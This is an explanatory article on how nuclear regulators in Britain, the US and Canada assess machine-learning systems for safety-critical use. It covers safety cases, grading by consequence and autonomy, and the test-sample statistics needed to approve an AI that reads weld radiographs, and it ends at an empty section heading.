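# Approving AI in safety-critical engineering: explainability, robustness, bias and security as criteria

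## What an approval decision asks for, and why trained models are hard to approve

Safety-critical engineering is the design and operation of systems, such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants and aircraft, whose failure can kill people or contaminate land. Operators of these systems want to use artificial intelligence (AI) to read inspection images, sort waste, detect failing equipment early and steer robots through places too radioactive for people. Most of these uses rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from example data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Before such a program is used near a hazard, somebody has to show that using it is safe enough, and somebody else has to check. Debate about the criteria for approval usually focuses on explainability, robustness, freedom from harmful bias, and security.

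AI has seen little use in safety roles so far. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024) reported that nobody in the British civil nuclear sector was yet using AI to deliver a critical safety or security function. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), its report on a trial in which regulators and operators worked through proposed AI uses together, ONR still found few examples of AI in operation anywhere, particularly in safety roles. In the United States, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) likewise found, in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that most uses had no safety function.

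### Who makes the case and who judges it

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Britain without a licence from ONR. The company holding the licence, the licensee, must produce an adequate safety case. (British nuclear documents often use the wider term "dutyholder".) ONR's inspectors assess that case against ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The 2026 edition is a consultation draft, and ONR aimed to publish the final text in December 2026, according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026). The draft restates the long-standing rule that the licensee has prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it.

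British safety law mostly sets goals that a licensee must achieve and leaves open how to achieve them. ONR therefore holds AI to the same principles as any other technology, so no rule forbids neural networks and no checklist guarantees their approval. This leaves the licensee to work out much of the argument for a trained model itself, whereas for a pressure vessel it can rely on decades of codes and precedent.

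Often a supplier, rather than the licensee, will have chosen the data, trained the model and run the first tests. The licensee must be what the industry calls an intelligent customer, able to specify what it needs, understand how the product fails and judge whether the evidence is good enough. The sandbox trial found that suppliers may regard training data and performance details as intellectual property, while the licensee needs them for its safety case. A licensee cannot rely on a supplier's tests if it has no access to them, so ONR advises settling these matters with suppliers early.

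### A safety case in miniature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Many authors arrange it as claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

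In this example, a licensee wants a model that reads vibration signals from a cooling pump and warns staff when a bearing is wearing out. The claims in the table follow the three that participants used in the sandbox trial, and the rest is invented.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficiently defined | Staff need seven days' warning, because replacing a bearing takes five | Analysis of pump faults; maintenance records; list of pump types and speeds covered |
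| The system meets the requirements at the start | The model gave timely warnings for pumps that played no part in its training, and those pumps resemble the ones on site | Results on independent recordings; comparison of the two sets of pumps |
| The system will go on meeting them | Staff would notice a change in pumps or sensors before the warnings became unreliable | Monitoring plan; sensor calibration records; rules for retesting after a change |

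The weak point is in the middle column. A thousand good test results are little evidence for approval if the pumps in the recordings do not resemble the pumps on site, and that resemblance has to be argued for.

The licensee could instead claim that a missed warning cannot leave the reactor without cooling, because a standby pump starts automatically when flow drops. The evidence then concerns a flow switch and a second pump, so an assessor hardly needs to examine the model. ONR accepts this kind of reasoning. Where conventional measures control the risk, the licensee only has to show that a failure of the AI could not lead to a bad outcome. But the licensee then gets little safety credit for the model. For instance, it could not cite the warnings as a reason for inspecting the pump less often.

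### How safe is safe enough

British employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In practice, the licensee must adopt a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

Inspectors use risk figures to help decide where to press for improvements. The draft ONR principles set two levels for any one person's annual risk of death from radiation accidents. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and below 1 in 1,000,000 inspectors should not seek further improvements. Neither figure replaces the legal duty, so even a plant well below the upper level must still take any further reasonable precautions.

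The ALARP test can support the use of AI as well as count against it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by a British safety consultancy for ONR, points out that using a model could be justifiable despite its flaws if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. A robot that sometimes takes a wrong turn might still be better than sending a person into a contaminated cell. The comparison has to be specific to the job, and the hard part is making an honest estimate of how the model fails.

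How much proof an assessor wants depends on safety classification. In the draft principles, licensees first sort safety functions (actions that must happen, such as shutting down the reactor) by the consequences of failure and how likely the function is to be needed. Category A functions play a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B functions make a significant contribution, and Category C covers the rest. Equipment gets its class from the function it serves. Class 1 equipment is a principal means of delivering a Category A function, and requirements become less strict for Class 2 and again for Class 3. American rules distinguish nonsafety, important-to-safety and safety-related items. "Safety-related" is the most demanding American group, but ONR uses the term for operational systems that also provide some safety benefit. Regulators also grade AI by consequence and by how much the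 system does on its own.

Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection, all of which must fail before harm occurs. The draft principles describe five levels: preventing faults by sound design, detecting and controlling abnormal operation, controlling faults that the design anticipates, managing severe accidents, and limiting the effects of a release. Layering is appealing because the failure probabilities of independent layers multiply. If a model misses a dangerous condition once in 100 occasions, and a conventional shutdown device independently fails once in 1,000, both fail together about once in 100,000 occasions.

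Layers of protection must fail independently. When one fault disables several layers at once, engineers call it a common cause failure, and ONR warns that this possibility, not the number of duplicate channels, limits overall reliability. Two copies of the same trained model make the same mistake on the same image, so a second copy protects against a broken computer but not against a bad model. This explains the interest in guards, which are separate, usually conventional, devices or programs that block or override an AI output outside set limits.

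### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In a neural network, the most common kind of model for images, the parameters are mostly weights that set how strongly each calculation affects the next. In supervised learning, people supply inputs labelled with the right answer, such as an image labelled "crack", and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs closely match the labels. The trained model then classifies unlabelled images.

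Developers use training data to set a model's parameters, validation data to check progress and choose between versions, and test data to estimate the performance reported in a safety case. Validation data often come from the same pool as the training data, but test data should be completely separate. If a team keeps adjusting its model after looking at the test results, the test data gradually become training data and the test score overstates the model's performance.

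Engineers also use unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data, which suits the search for unusual sensor readings. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, often in a simulator, and training favours those that score higher on a reward function written by the designers. This is one way to produce a controller.

A static model, whose parameters stay fixed once it enters use, is already hard to approve. A continuously learning model changes with the data it processes in operation. Adelard considers approving such a model impractical in most cases, because the licensee would have to show that every possible future change is safe. The sandbox trial also left out continuous learning.

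### What breaks

Conventional safety software starts from a written specification, which might require a valve to close within two seconds once pressure passes 90 bar. A programmer codes that rule, a reviewer compares the code with the requirement line by line, and a tester tries 89, 90 and 91 bar. The tester doesn't have to try every pressure from 91 to 200 bar, because the reviewer can see that the code treats them all alike.

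When the requirement is "find the people in this image", nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible image. Adelard notes that if somebody could, a conventional program would probably do the job. So the developers collect examples, which become the real specification. If the engineers meant "people in any posture" but the examples show only people standing up, the gap does not appear in any requirements document.

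Code review does not show what a neural network will do with an image, because that depends on the network's weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The code that runs the network consists largely of routine multiplication and addition, and a reviewer can use established tools to prove that it will not crash.

That leaves testing, but there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, which is roughly a 1 followed by 24,000 zeros. The number of inputs would not matter if similar inputs reliably produced similar outputs, as with the valve, but in trained models they often do not. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier Adelard study, illustrates the problem with two defects that lie between neighbouring test cases, so every test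 passes and neither defect is found. Testing can still support a statistical estimate of how often a model errs on inputs of a given kind, but this is weaker than showing that the model meets each requirement.

Trained models are also harder to repair. A programmer who finds a fault in the valve code changes a line and retests what that line affects. If a model misses people in white overalls, its developer has to add examples and train it again. Retraining changes the model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to get right, so most of the testing has to be repeated.

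Conventional software is not tested exhaustively either, and it too ships with hidden bugs. British policy already allows for this. Licensees justify a computer-based safety system both by showing excellence in how the developers produced it and by using independent measures, such as outside testing and analysis, to build confidence in the result. Both justifications are weaker for trained models. Good development practice is still unsettled, and following it does not remove faults stage by stage as it does in ordinary software. Independent examiners are largely limited to feeding in inputs and observing the outputs.

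Lee and colleagues go further and argue that AI undermines nearly all the premises of the classical safety case, including that the same inputs give the same outputs and that the configuration stays fixed after approval. They mainly have in mind generative systems, the kind that write text or act as agents. A static image classifier satisfies more of these premises, since it can be fully repeatable and the licensee can freeze it. But nobody can tell what it will do with an untried input without running it.

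Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software in any but the simplest applications. The ONR sandbox participants found no fundamental reason why the uses they examined would be incompatible with existing regulation. These findings are compatible because Adelard judged the component, while the sandbox participants judged whole systems in which a model performs one narrow task, with people and other protections around it. The sandbox is weak evidence that such systems could be approved, because the participants worked from limited information and mock assurance cases, and ONR states that its report is not a formal regulatory position.

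### The criteria, and the question behind each

Trustworthiness is the overall judgement that people may justifiably rely on a system for its stated use. It cannot be measured directly. Adelard reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists nine characteristics behind it, from accuracy and security to privacy, and that different parties will weigh them differently. It also matters who makes the judgement. A survey showing that operators trust a system measures only their attitudes, and their trust may be misplaced.

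Explainability is the degree to which people can get correct and usable reasons for a model's output. It includes faithfulness, which means that an explanation reflects what produced the output and does not merely sound plausible. The assessor asks who needs the reason, what they will do with it, and how the licensee knows it is correct. ONR also uses the word more broadly, for the licensee's duty to explain how the whole system stays safe, and how much explanation it requires depends on the safety claim. A licensee can meet that duty with a model whose individual outputs nobody can explain, provided the safety claim does not depend on those outputs.

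Robustness means keeping the required performance when inputs are noisy, unusual, changed or hostile. The usual threat is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test the model and the data it receives in use. A new camera or an ageing motor can cause it. Licensees limit the problem by defining an operating domain, the written set of conditions in which the system is approved to work. An assessor wants to know whether the model performs as required across that whole domain, and how staff would find out that the plant had drifted outside it.

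"Bias" has three senses that call for different evidence:

- Data bias is systematic skew in training or test data, such as too few records of failures. The question is what the data leave out, and whether the missing cases are the dangerous ones.
- Group bias means error rates that differ between groups of people. Here the assessor needs results for each group, since a good average can hide a bad minority result.
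- Automation bias belongs to the user: it is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If a safety case counts on an operator to catch the model's mistakes, the assessor should ask for evidence that operators do catch them, in the time available.

Security is protection against deliberate interference with the data, the model, or the equipment and software around it. Assessing it means working out who could tamper with any of these, including through the supply chain, and what would happen at the plant as a result. Security belongs in the safety argument. According to the 2021 study for ONR, a safety case that ignores security threats is incomplete and unconvincing, and the "air gap" supposed to separate plant systems from outside networks is often a myth.

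The criteria can conflict, as with face recognition at the door of a controlled area. The software scores how closely a face matches a stored photograph and opens the door above a set threshold. A higher threshold admits fewer impostors but turns away more authorised staff. Adelard mentions making such a system favour refusal as an example of choosing the safe failure, but notes that what counts as safe depends on the application. Refusal keeps intruders out, but it creates a new hazard when an operator must reach a control panel during a fault. If the model's error rates differ between groups, some operators will be locked out more often than others. Under the draft ONR principles, no single requirement should dominate a design. A sensible licensee would probably keep the strict threshold and add a conventional way through, such as an emergency release that sounds an alarm. It would then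 base its claim about emergency access on the release, which engineers already know how to test.

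## How nuclear regulators grade AI by consequence and autonomy

A regulator should want far more evidence for a model that moves control rods than for one that suggests when to service a pump. In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sorts uses of AI by how much damage a failure could do and how much the AI does on its own.

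The regulators state that the paper sets no requirements and is not guidance, and that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still want to assess it themselves. It is useful mainly as a record of what three regulators with different legal systems agreed on. The paper covers five areas: existing safety and security engineering principles, human and organisational factors, the architecture around the AI, management of the AI over its life, and documentation of its safety and security.

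Much of the regulators' advice is standard nuclear engineering. Designers should choose the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can work out how simple equipment fails. For some jobs, this rules AI out. No specific standard exists for an AI aid to control-room operators, so a licensee that wants one should start with the standards for control rooms and software, and find another way to manage the risk wherever those do not fit. The regulators also say a licensee cannot assume that a model trained in one part of a site will work in another, such as a camera model trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building and then moved to a room of safety equipment.

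### Consequence against autonomy

CNSC, ONR and NRC distinguish autonomy from automation. A conventional protection system that shuts a reactor down when a temperature passes its limit is automatic because it follows a prewritten rule, whereas an autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for. The regulators' four-box grid has autonomy on one axis and the significance of a failure on the other. Three of the examples below are theirs, and the bottom-right one is an addition.

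| | AI informs or assists a person | AI acts with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Aid to designing or maintaining safety systems | AI-optimised control and protection |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Analysis of turbine maintenance data | The same analysis, if the software changed the maintenance schedule itself |

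People can check a design aid's output before anyone acts on it. But an error they miss could end up in a safety system, so the regulators want a robust checking process. With control and protection software, a person might be able to check each output in principle but not in the time available, so either the AI has to work or more robust equipment has to deal with its failures.

The turbine software could do more harm than its position in the grid suggests. It looks for maintenance that the operator could reduce. If the operator cuts too much, the turbine may trip more often, some of those trips will shut down the reactor, and each shutdown puts an unnecessary demand on the safety systems. So before placing a system in the grid, a licensee has to trace the effects of wrong outputs through the plant, not just look at what the system is connected to.

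An ordinary risk matrix plots how bad a failure would be against how likely it is. This grid uses autonomy instead of likelihood, and the regulators do not claim that it quantifies risk. They write elsewhere in the paper that nobody yet has a method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. Taken literally, that is too strong, since testing can estimate an error rate for a given kind of input. But the probability of failure in service also depends on how often the plant will produce other kinds of input, which testing does not show.

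If a licensee cannot justify a failure rate for the model, it cannot multiply failure rates across the layers of defence in depth. The regulators suggest that reliability may have to come from the architecture instead, for instance from guards on the AI's outputs.

### Whether anyone would notice a failure

Adelard's 2026 work for ONR extends the grid by dividing autonomy into four levels. Its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) assigns a relative risk to each level.

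| Level | What the AI does | Example | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Presents information and leaves the interpretation to the operator | Finding plant documents in answer to a question | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions or points out anomalies for a person to review | Highlighting a person in a security camera feed | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope, which an operator can veto | Adjusting the flow through one pipe | Medium |
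| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions across several systems, with limited oversight | A vehicle that plans its own route | High |

Adelard then grades systems a second way, by the effect of their failures on safety functions and by whether anyone would detect those failures.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
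| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

A failure counts as detectable if conventional monitors or a human supervisor would easily notice it at once or soon afterwards. It counts as undetectable if finding it takes in-depth analysis, or if the output is plausible but wrong.

Plausible errors raise the grade because both automated checks and engineers can miss them. Suppose a model predicts how many days a pump bearing has left, and the true answer is 4. A simple range check would reject an output of minus 3 or 90,000 but accept 40. The engineer would probably accept it too, having seen similar figures every week. With both safeguards having failed, the error can stay hidden until the bearing fails. A better check would have to work out the correct answer itself, and a conventional program that could do that would make the AI unnecessary.

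The low grade for advice is only relative, and Adelard notes that an informative or advisory system could still pose a high risk if it might mislead operators about critical plant operations. Such a system would get the highest grade in the detectability table if its errors were hard to spot. Adelard gives no rule for combining the two grades, so a cautious licensee would take the higher one.

Grading advice as low risk makes sense only if people reject bad advice, and Adelard describes several reasons why they may not. Operators who have seen a model do well on easy cases may trust it on hard ones, or keep trusting it after the plant has changed and the model has become less accurate. A summary may leave out something critical, which is harder to notice than a wrong figure. If the licensee bought the system to get through more work or employ less skilled staff, the people checking it will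 have less time or knowledge to do so. CNSC, ONR and NRC add that reactor operators train to trust their instruments, which are so predictable that operators can memorise the logic circuits. Operators might extend that trust to an AI display in the same room without good reason.

In *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly notes that a person who accepts every AI recommendation is not serving as a backstop. This is an expert report and does not represent a consensus of the agency's member states. It describes a gradual route to autonomy, in which the AI first makes recommendations alongside normal operations, then acts under supervision, and finally acts alone if it has performed well.

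However, if operators corrected the model's mistakes during the supervised stages, a good record from those stages shows how the operators and the model performed together, so it is weak evidence for removing the operators. The licensee would need a separate log of what the model would have done by itself.

### Why failure frequency is missing

Adelard left the frequency of failures out of its detectability table because it may be hard to determine. A model is more likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data, and how often those inputs occur depends on what happens to the plant in future, including sensors ageing and other equipment developing faults. Retraining the model also changes how often it fails.

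Because the grade leaves out how often errors occur, a model that errs once in ten uses gets the same grade as one that errs once in a million, if their errors have the same effect and are equally hard to detect. The grade can therefore guide how much evidence to ask for, but it is not an estimate of how safe the system is. Frequency also matters in systems that seem unrelated to safety. Adelard warns that frequent failures or false alarms in such a system can put stress on operators and other plant systems, and so increase risk.

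Adelard recommends starting with simple, less critical systems, and developing methods for systems with at most limited control before attempting full autonomy. Early candidates include software that predicts maintenance needs or draws operators' attention to particular alarms. Systems whose errors can be contained by conventional guards would be harder, and AI that directly performs critical safety functions harder still. AI in control rooms belongs to the last of three phases, which covers years three to ten, and Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first.

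Adelard also argues against using fixed levels to describe how hard a system is to assure, because the difficulty depends on the particular model and assurance methods are improving. This argument is slightly at odds with its own tables, which probably work best as a way for a licensee and a regulator to start discussing a system.

### What existing rules already allow

In June 2023, the NRC began reviewing whether its existing rules would hinder the use of AI. The review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the regulations. According to the NRC, the review's October 2024 report found the framework generally sufficient, though clarification or further guidance might help in some areas.

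The Southwest Research Institute, a contractor, did the analysis. As Nuclear Engineering International describes it, the analysts considered whether AI had a use within the scope of each guide, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that use, and whether it gave reviewers enough help to evaluate it. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, fewer than one in seven. The largest group of these guides covers periodic testing and monitoring, and implies that a person does the work. Others cover keeping control-room air safe to breathe during an accident, and would need a new focus if a plant ran without people there.

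The regulations themselves caused fewer problems. Most require an action to happen without specifying that a human must perform it, and most leave the method of calculation open. The exceptions are the rules on modelling emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well a material resists the growth of cracks), which require physics-based models with particular attributes. A purely data-driven model would not meet those rules as written, even if its predictions were accurate.

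The finding means that the rules rarely forbid AI, but it doesn't settle what evidence applicants should submit. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, called federal regulations fairly flexible but said that verifying qualities such as explainability was "a little more nuanced", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Later that year, Dennis reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025) that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether a submission is complete.

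Dennis's working group preferred to write new guidance, which could range from a desk guide for staff to a universal guide on AI. The options it found least desirable included new rulemaking, relying on industry standards and changing nothing. At a workshop summarized in Lamb (2024), *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, industry representatives had asked NRC to consider a more hands-on approach, regulatory sandboxes, which ONR had already tried.

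The core-cooling rule illustrates the trade-off between prescriptive regulation, which specifies methods, and Britain's goal-setting approach. A prescriptive rule makes it clear what to submit, but it also ties applicants to the technology its drafters had in mind. A British licensee could propose a data-driven model for the same calculation, but would have little precedent to rely on. ONR (2025) noted that a government taskforce had praised the British framework for its adaptability. However, the two countries differ less than these labels suggest, because most American rules also leave the method open and British guidance can become almost prescriptive.

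### From principles to evidence

A licensee could read all five areas of the 2024 paper and still not know what to put in its safety case. The regulators often say that a question needs attention, such as when an operator who has taken over from the AI can hand control back, without saying what a good answer would be.

Adelard makes the same criticism of AI principles in general. It sorted principles published by bodies including the British government and a European Union expert group into nine categories, among them security, fairness, transparency and human oversight. It found very little discussion of how to apply the principles to an engineered system. Principles can also conflict, and a system that meets them all may still be unsafe. They mostly leave out the ordinary properties that engineers check in any reliable computer system.

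The IAEA report states that explainability usually takes priority over predictive accuracy in safety-critical applications. A licensee that applies this without first establishing who needs the explanation and what they will do with it could choose a model whose reasoning is easier to follow but that misses more cracks.

Adelard proposes turning each principle into a claim and breaking that claim into smaller ones until it is clear what evidence each needs. In an invented example where an AI recommends valve settings, the main claim about human oversight might be that an operator will reject a dangerous recommendation before it takes effect. For that to be true, the operator needs plant readings that do not come through the AI and enough time to compare them with the recommendation. Design documents and a timing analysis could support those two claims. A third claim, that operators do reject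 bad recommendations, needs a simulator trial that mixes wrong recommendations with correct ones.

This is an improvement because an assessor can see which evidence is missing, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough. If operators catch 18 of 20 planted errors, somebody still has to decide whether missing one in ten is acceptable. That depends on what other protection the plant has and on how often the AI makes such errors, which the licensee may be unable to say. This might not matter much for a low-consequence system, but for a high-consequence one the licensee would probably have to base its main safety claim on something other than the operator.

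### The complaint that regulation is already too cautious

The UK's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), produced for a taskforce set up by the Prime Minister, made almost the opposite complaint, that nuclear regulation demands too much. It found that regulators frequently make "overly conservative and costly decisions" out of proportion to the risk. It argues that the system encourages everyone to avoid risk because it punishes failure but cannot reward success. It adds that licensees treat examples of good practice as fixed requirements, and that regulators too often say something is not good enough without saying what would be.

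One of Fingleton's examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which has its spent fuel pool on an upper deck. During the British design assessment, some ONR inspectors challenged this by citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit from Sizewell B, a reactor with a fundamentally different design. One suggested alternative, a ramp, needed a 230-metre structure. The original design was eventually accepted, after significant extra time and cost. The developer also added expensive air filters that, by Fingleton's account, reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

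Fingleton wants the government to define what level of risk is tolerable. Regulators would presume that a risk below the "broadly acceptable" level is already as low as reasonably practicable, unless there were strong reasons to think otherwise. He would also replace the gross disproportion test with simple proportionality, which would weaken the current duty to adopt precautions. He recommends AI as a tool for safety experts and does not treat it as a special danger.

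The energy minister, Michael Shanks (2026), accepted the finding that the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025: Government Response*. According to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026), regulators and government are working on a plan to make regulation more proportionate, with new methods fully in place by mid-2027. Lawyers are less sure about the wider package of reforms, and 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) raises the question of how much it might reduce regulatory independence.

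Fingleton's complaint is most convincing for AI whose failure would have minor consequences. A licensee that had to justify maintenance software as if it were a reactor protection system would probably abandon the software and lose any safety benefit it offered. Despite its disclaimer, the 2024 paper could add to this problem if licensees treat its lists of considerations as what inspectors expect to see.

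The complaint is weaker for AI used in control or protection. Engineers could calculate how little the air filters achieved and compare that with their price, but they cannot yet do the same for a model whose failure probability they do not know. They therefore could not use a rule of proportionality to decide when they had checked the model enough.

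## Reading weld radiographs: how much test evidence is enough

Weld inspection is one area where engineers routinely quantify how often a detector misses a defect. To inspect a weld, a radiographer puts a source of X-rays or gamma rays on one side and a film on the other. Gas pores, wormholes (long, thin cavities) and places where the metal did not fuse let more radiation through than sound metal does, so they appear as darker marks on the film. If the radiographer overlooks one, the weld may later leak radioactive material. ONR's latest sandbox trial examined a proposal to use AI for most of the film reading.

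### Two British trials

The trial ran from September 2025 to March 2026, with money from a government fund. ONR led it, and the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator took part. The weld proposal came from Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, the developer of the Hinkley Point C power station. The other proposal, on nuclear waste, came from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services.

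For each case, participants agreed online what the AI was for, spent half a day on a draft safety case, and then worked through the hardest parts in person. They based their mock safety cases on the same three claims as the cooling-pump example. They discussed what evidence each would need and whether a licensee could probably get it, but did not have to produce it all. So although ONR found no fundamental obstacle, it left open whether the weld system would be safe enough. That would depend on the detailed design and use, and an independent regulatory team would assess any real application.

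An earlier trial had been more pessimistic about quantifying reliability. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes an eight-month exercise, completed in 2023, on using AI to find structural defects and to control robot arms that handle highly radioactive material in a sealed box. The participants concluded that nobody could yet make a numerical claim about an AI component's reliability, and worried that such figures might encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they advised assuming that the component will fail, with a failure probability of 1.

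The weld model's developers nevertheless set a numerical target. This target is consistent with the pilot's advice if it describes only how often the model finds a given kind of defect in a given kind of film. A licensee could use that number to decide whether the model is worth having, and still base its safety case on other measures, such as pressure tests and leak detection.

### The proposed system

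The system uses two static models. The first sorts radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and the second sorts the defects into "actionable" and "acceptable". ONR describes the radiographer's role in two ways. In one, a radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and periodically checks the cleared films. In the other, the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions, so most false alarms would also go unchecked and could lead to repairs on sound welds. The calculations below use the first description. ONR roughly estimates the benefits at £20 million for a typical new-build project.

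The target is a 90% probability of detection for actionable defects, at 95% confidence, which ONR calls the current industry standard. Probability of detection is the chance that an inspection finds a defect that is present. The two models must meet the target together, because an actionable defect is missed if the first model clears the film or the second calls the defect acceptable. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the pair finds only 81% of actionable defects. Each would need to be right about 95% of the time to meet the target.

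### Why 29 defects are enough, and 30,000 may not be available

Suppose a model finds each defect with probability p, and its errors on different defects are independent. The chance that it finds all n defects in a test is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a model with a detection rate of only p would pass no more than 5% of the time:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

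For p = 0.9, this gives 28.4, so the model must find 29 defects out of 29. If the tester allows one miss, the model has more ways to pass, so the test needs more defects. The condition becomes 0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, and the smallest n that satisfies it is 46.

| Detection rate to show, at 95% confidence | Defects needed with no misses | Defects needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
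| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.99% (fewer than 1 miss in 10,000) | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

*Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an explainer from the American standards body ASTM, describes how the aerospace industry uses the first row to test inspectors. Each candidate gets 29 chances to find a crack. Anyone who misses one may get 17 more, and must find the crack every time. This second chance makes the exam slightly easier than the stated standard. An inspector who truly detects exactly 90% of cracks has a 4.7% chance of finding the first 29, and about a 7% chance of passing overall.

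Good models often fail this test too. A model with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 defects, and even a model with a 99% rate fails about a quarter of the time. Developers will therefore be tempted to try again. If a team submits ten versions that each find only 90% of defects, and each is tested on a fresh set of 29, there is a 38% chance that at least one passes. An assessor should ask how many versions were tested, as well as how the best one scored.

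According to a handbook on aircraft damage tolerance hosted by AFGROW, a crack-growth software project, the people who set the 90% and 95% values chose them because higher values would have required much larger samples. They did not derive the values from an acceptable rate of leaks.

Testing alone cannot support the strongest safety claims, because no manufacturer has the 30,000 different defective welds in the last row of the table available for testing. But the licensee may not need such a high detection rate if defective welds are rare. If 1% of welds have an actionable defect and the system finds 99% of those, about one weld in 10,000 goes into service with an undetected defect. Demonstrating a 99% detection rate takes 299 defects. The licensee also needs evidence that its welders will keep the defect rate at 1%.

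### What counts as a separate, representative defect

The formula works only if the trials are independent. AFGROW points out that repeated inspections of one crack give no information about how detection varies between cracks. This is even clearer for a static model, which should always produce the same output from the same image. Rotating or brightening the image tests how the model handles those changes, but not whether it can find a different crack. A test with 29 images of three cracks is therefore closer to three independent trials than to 29.

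ASTM adds that all the defects must be of the same type and size, because otherwise there is no single detection rate to estimate. Finding 29 large pores shows little about a thin line where the metal did not fuse. To cover a range of sizes, engineers usually fit a curve instead. Annis and Gandossi (2012), in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*, use this one, where a is the defect size and b₀ and b₁ are numbers estimated from the test:

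ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = b₀ + b₁ × a

Suppose a model finds half of all 2 mm defects and 90% of 3 mm defects. On this curve of detection rate against defect size, it finds about 99% of 4 mm defects and only 10% of 1 mm defects. The same model could therefore score 50% or 99%, depending on whether the tester picked 2 mm or 4 mm defects. Annis and Gandossi recommend at least 60 defects for such a curve, and warn that smaller samples can produce absurd results, such as a curve on which bigger defects are harder to find. Size is the most important factor, but even a long crack can be almost invisible on a radiograph if it lies at the wrong angle to the beam.

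Engineers also use a curve to connect the test to safety. They read off the flaw size at which they can claim 90% detection with 95% confidence, and compare it with the size the structure can tolerate. According to *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022), NASA engineers assume that the part contains the largest flaw most qualified inspectors might miss, in the worst place and orientation, and then check whether the part would survive. A 90% detection rate may be ample for defects far smaller than the weld can tolerate, but poor for defects about to cause a leak.

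### What happens to 10,000 films

Suppose the system reads 10,000 films, of which 1% show an actionable defect. It finds 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, apart from the 90% target.

| | Actionable defect | No actionable defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged for review** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

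The false alarm rate is 5%, but sound welds vastly outnumber bad ones, so only 15% of the flagged films have an actionable defect. If only 0.1% of all films had actionable defects, the share of flagged films with one would fall below 2%. A radiographer who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may look less carefully at the next film.

The radiographer also checks 5% of the films that the system did not flag, or about 471 films. On average, this sample contains 0.5 of the ten defects that the system missed. Even a radiographer who makes no mistakes has a 60% chance of finding none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, that radiographer would have to read about 26% of the unflagged films, or more than 2,400.

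A clean sample is also weak evidence that the system is working. If the system had missed 58 of the 100 defects, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would still be about 5%. Periodic checks could catch a collapse in performance but could not confirm the 90% figure.

### Choosing between misses and false alarms

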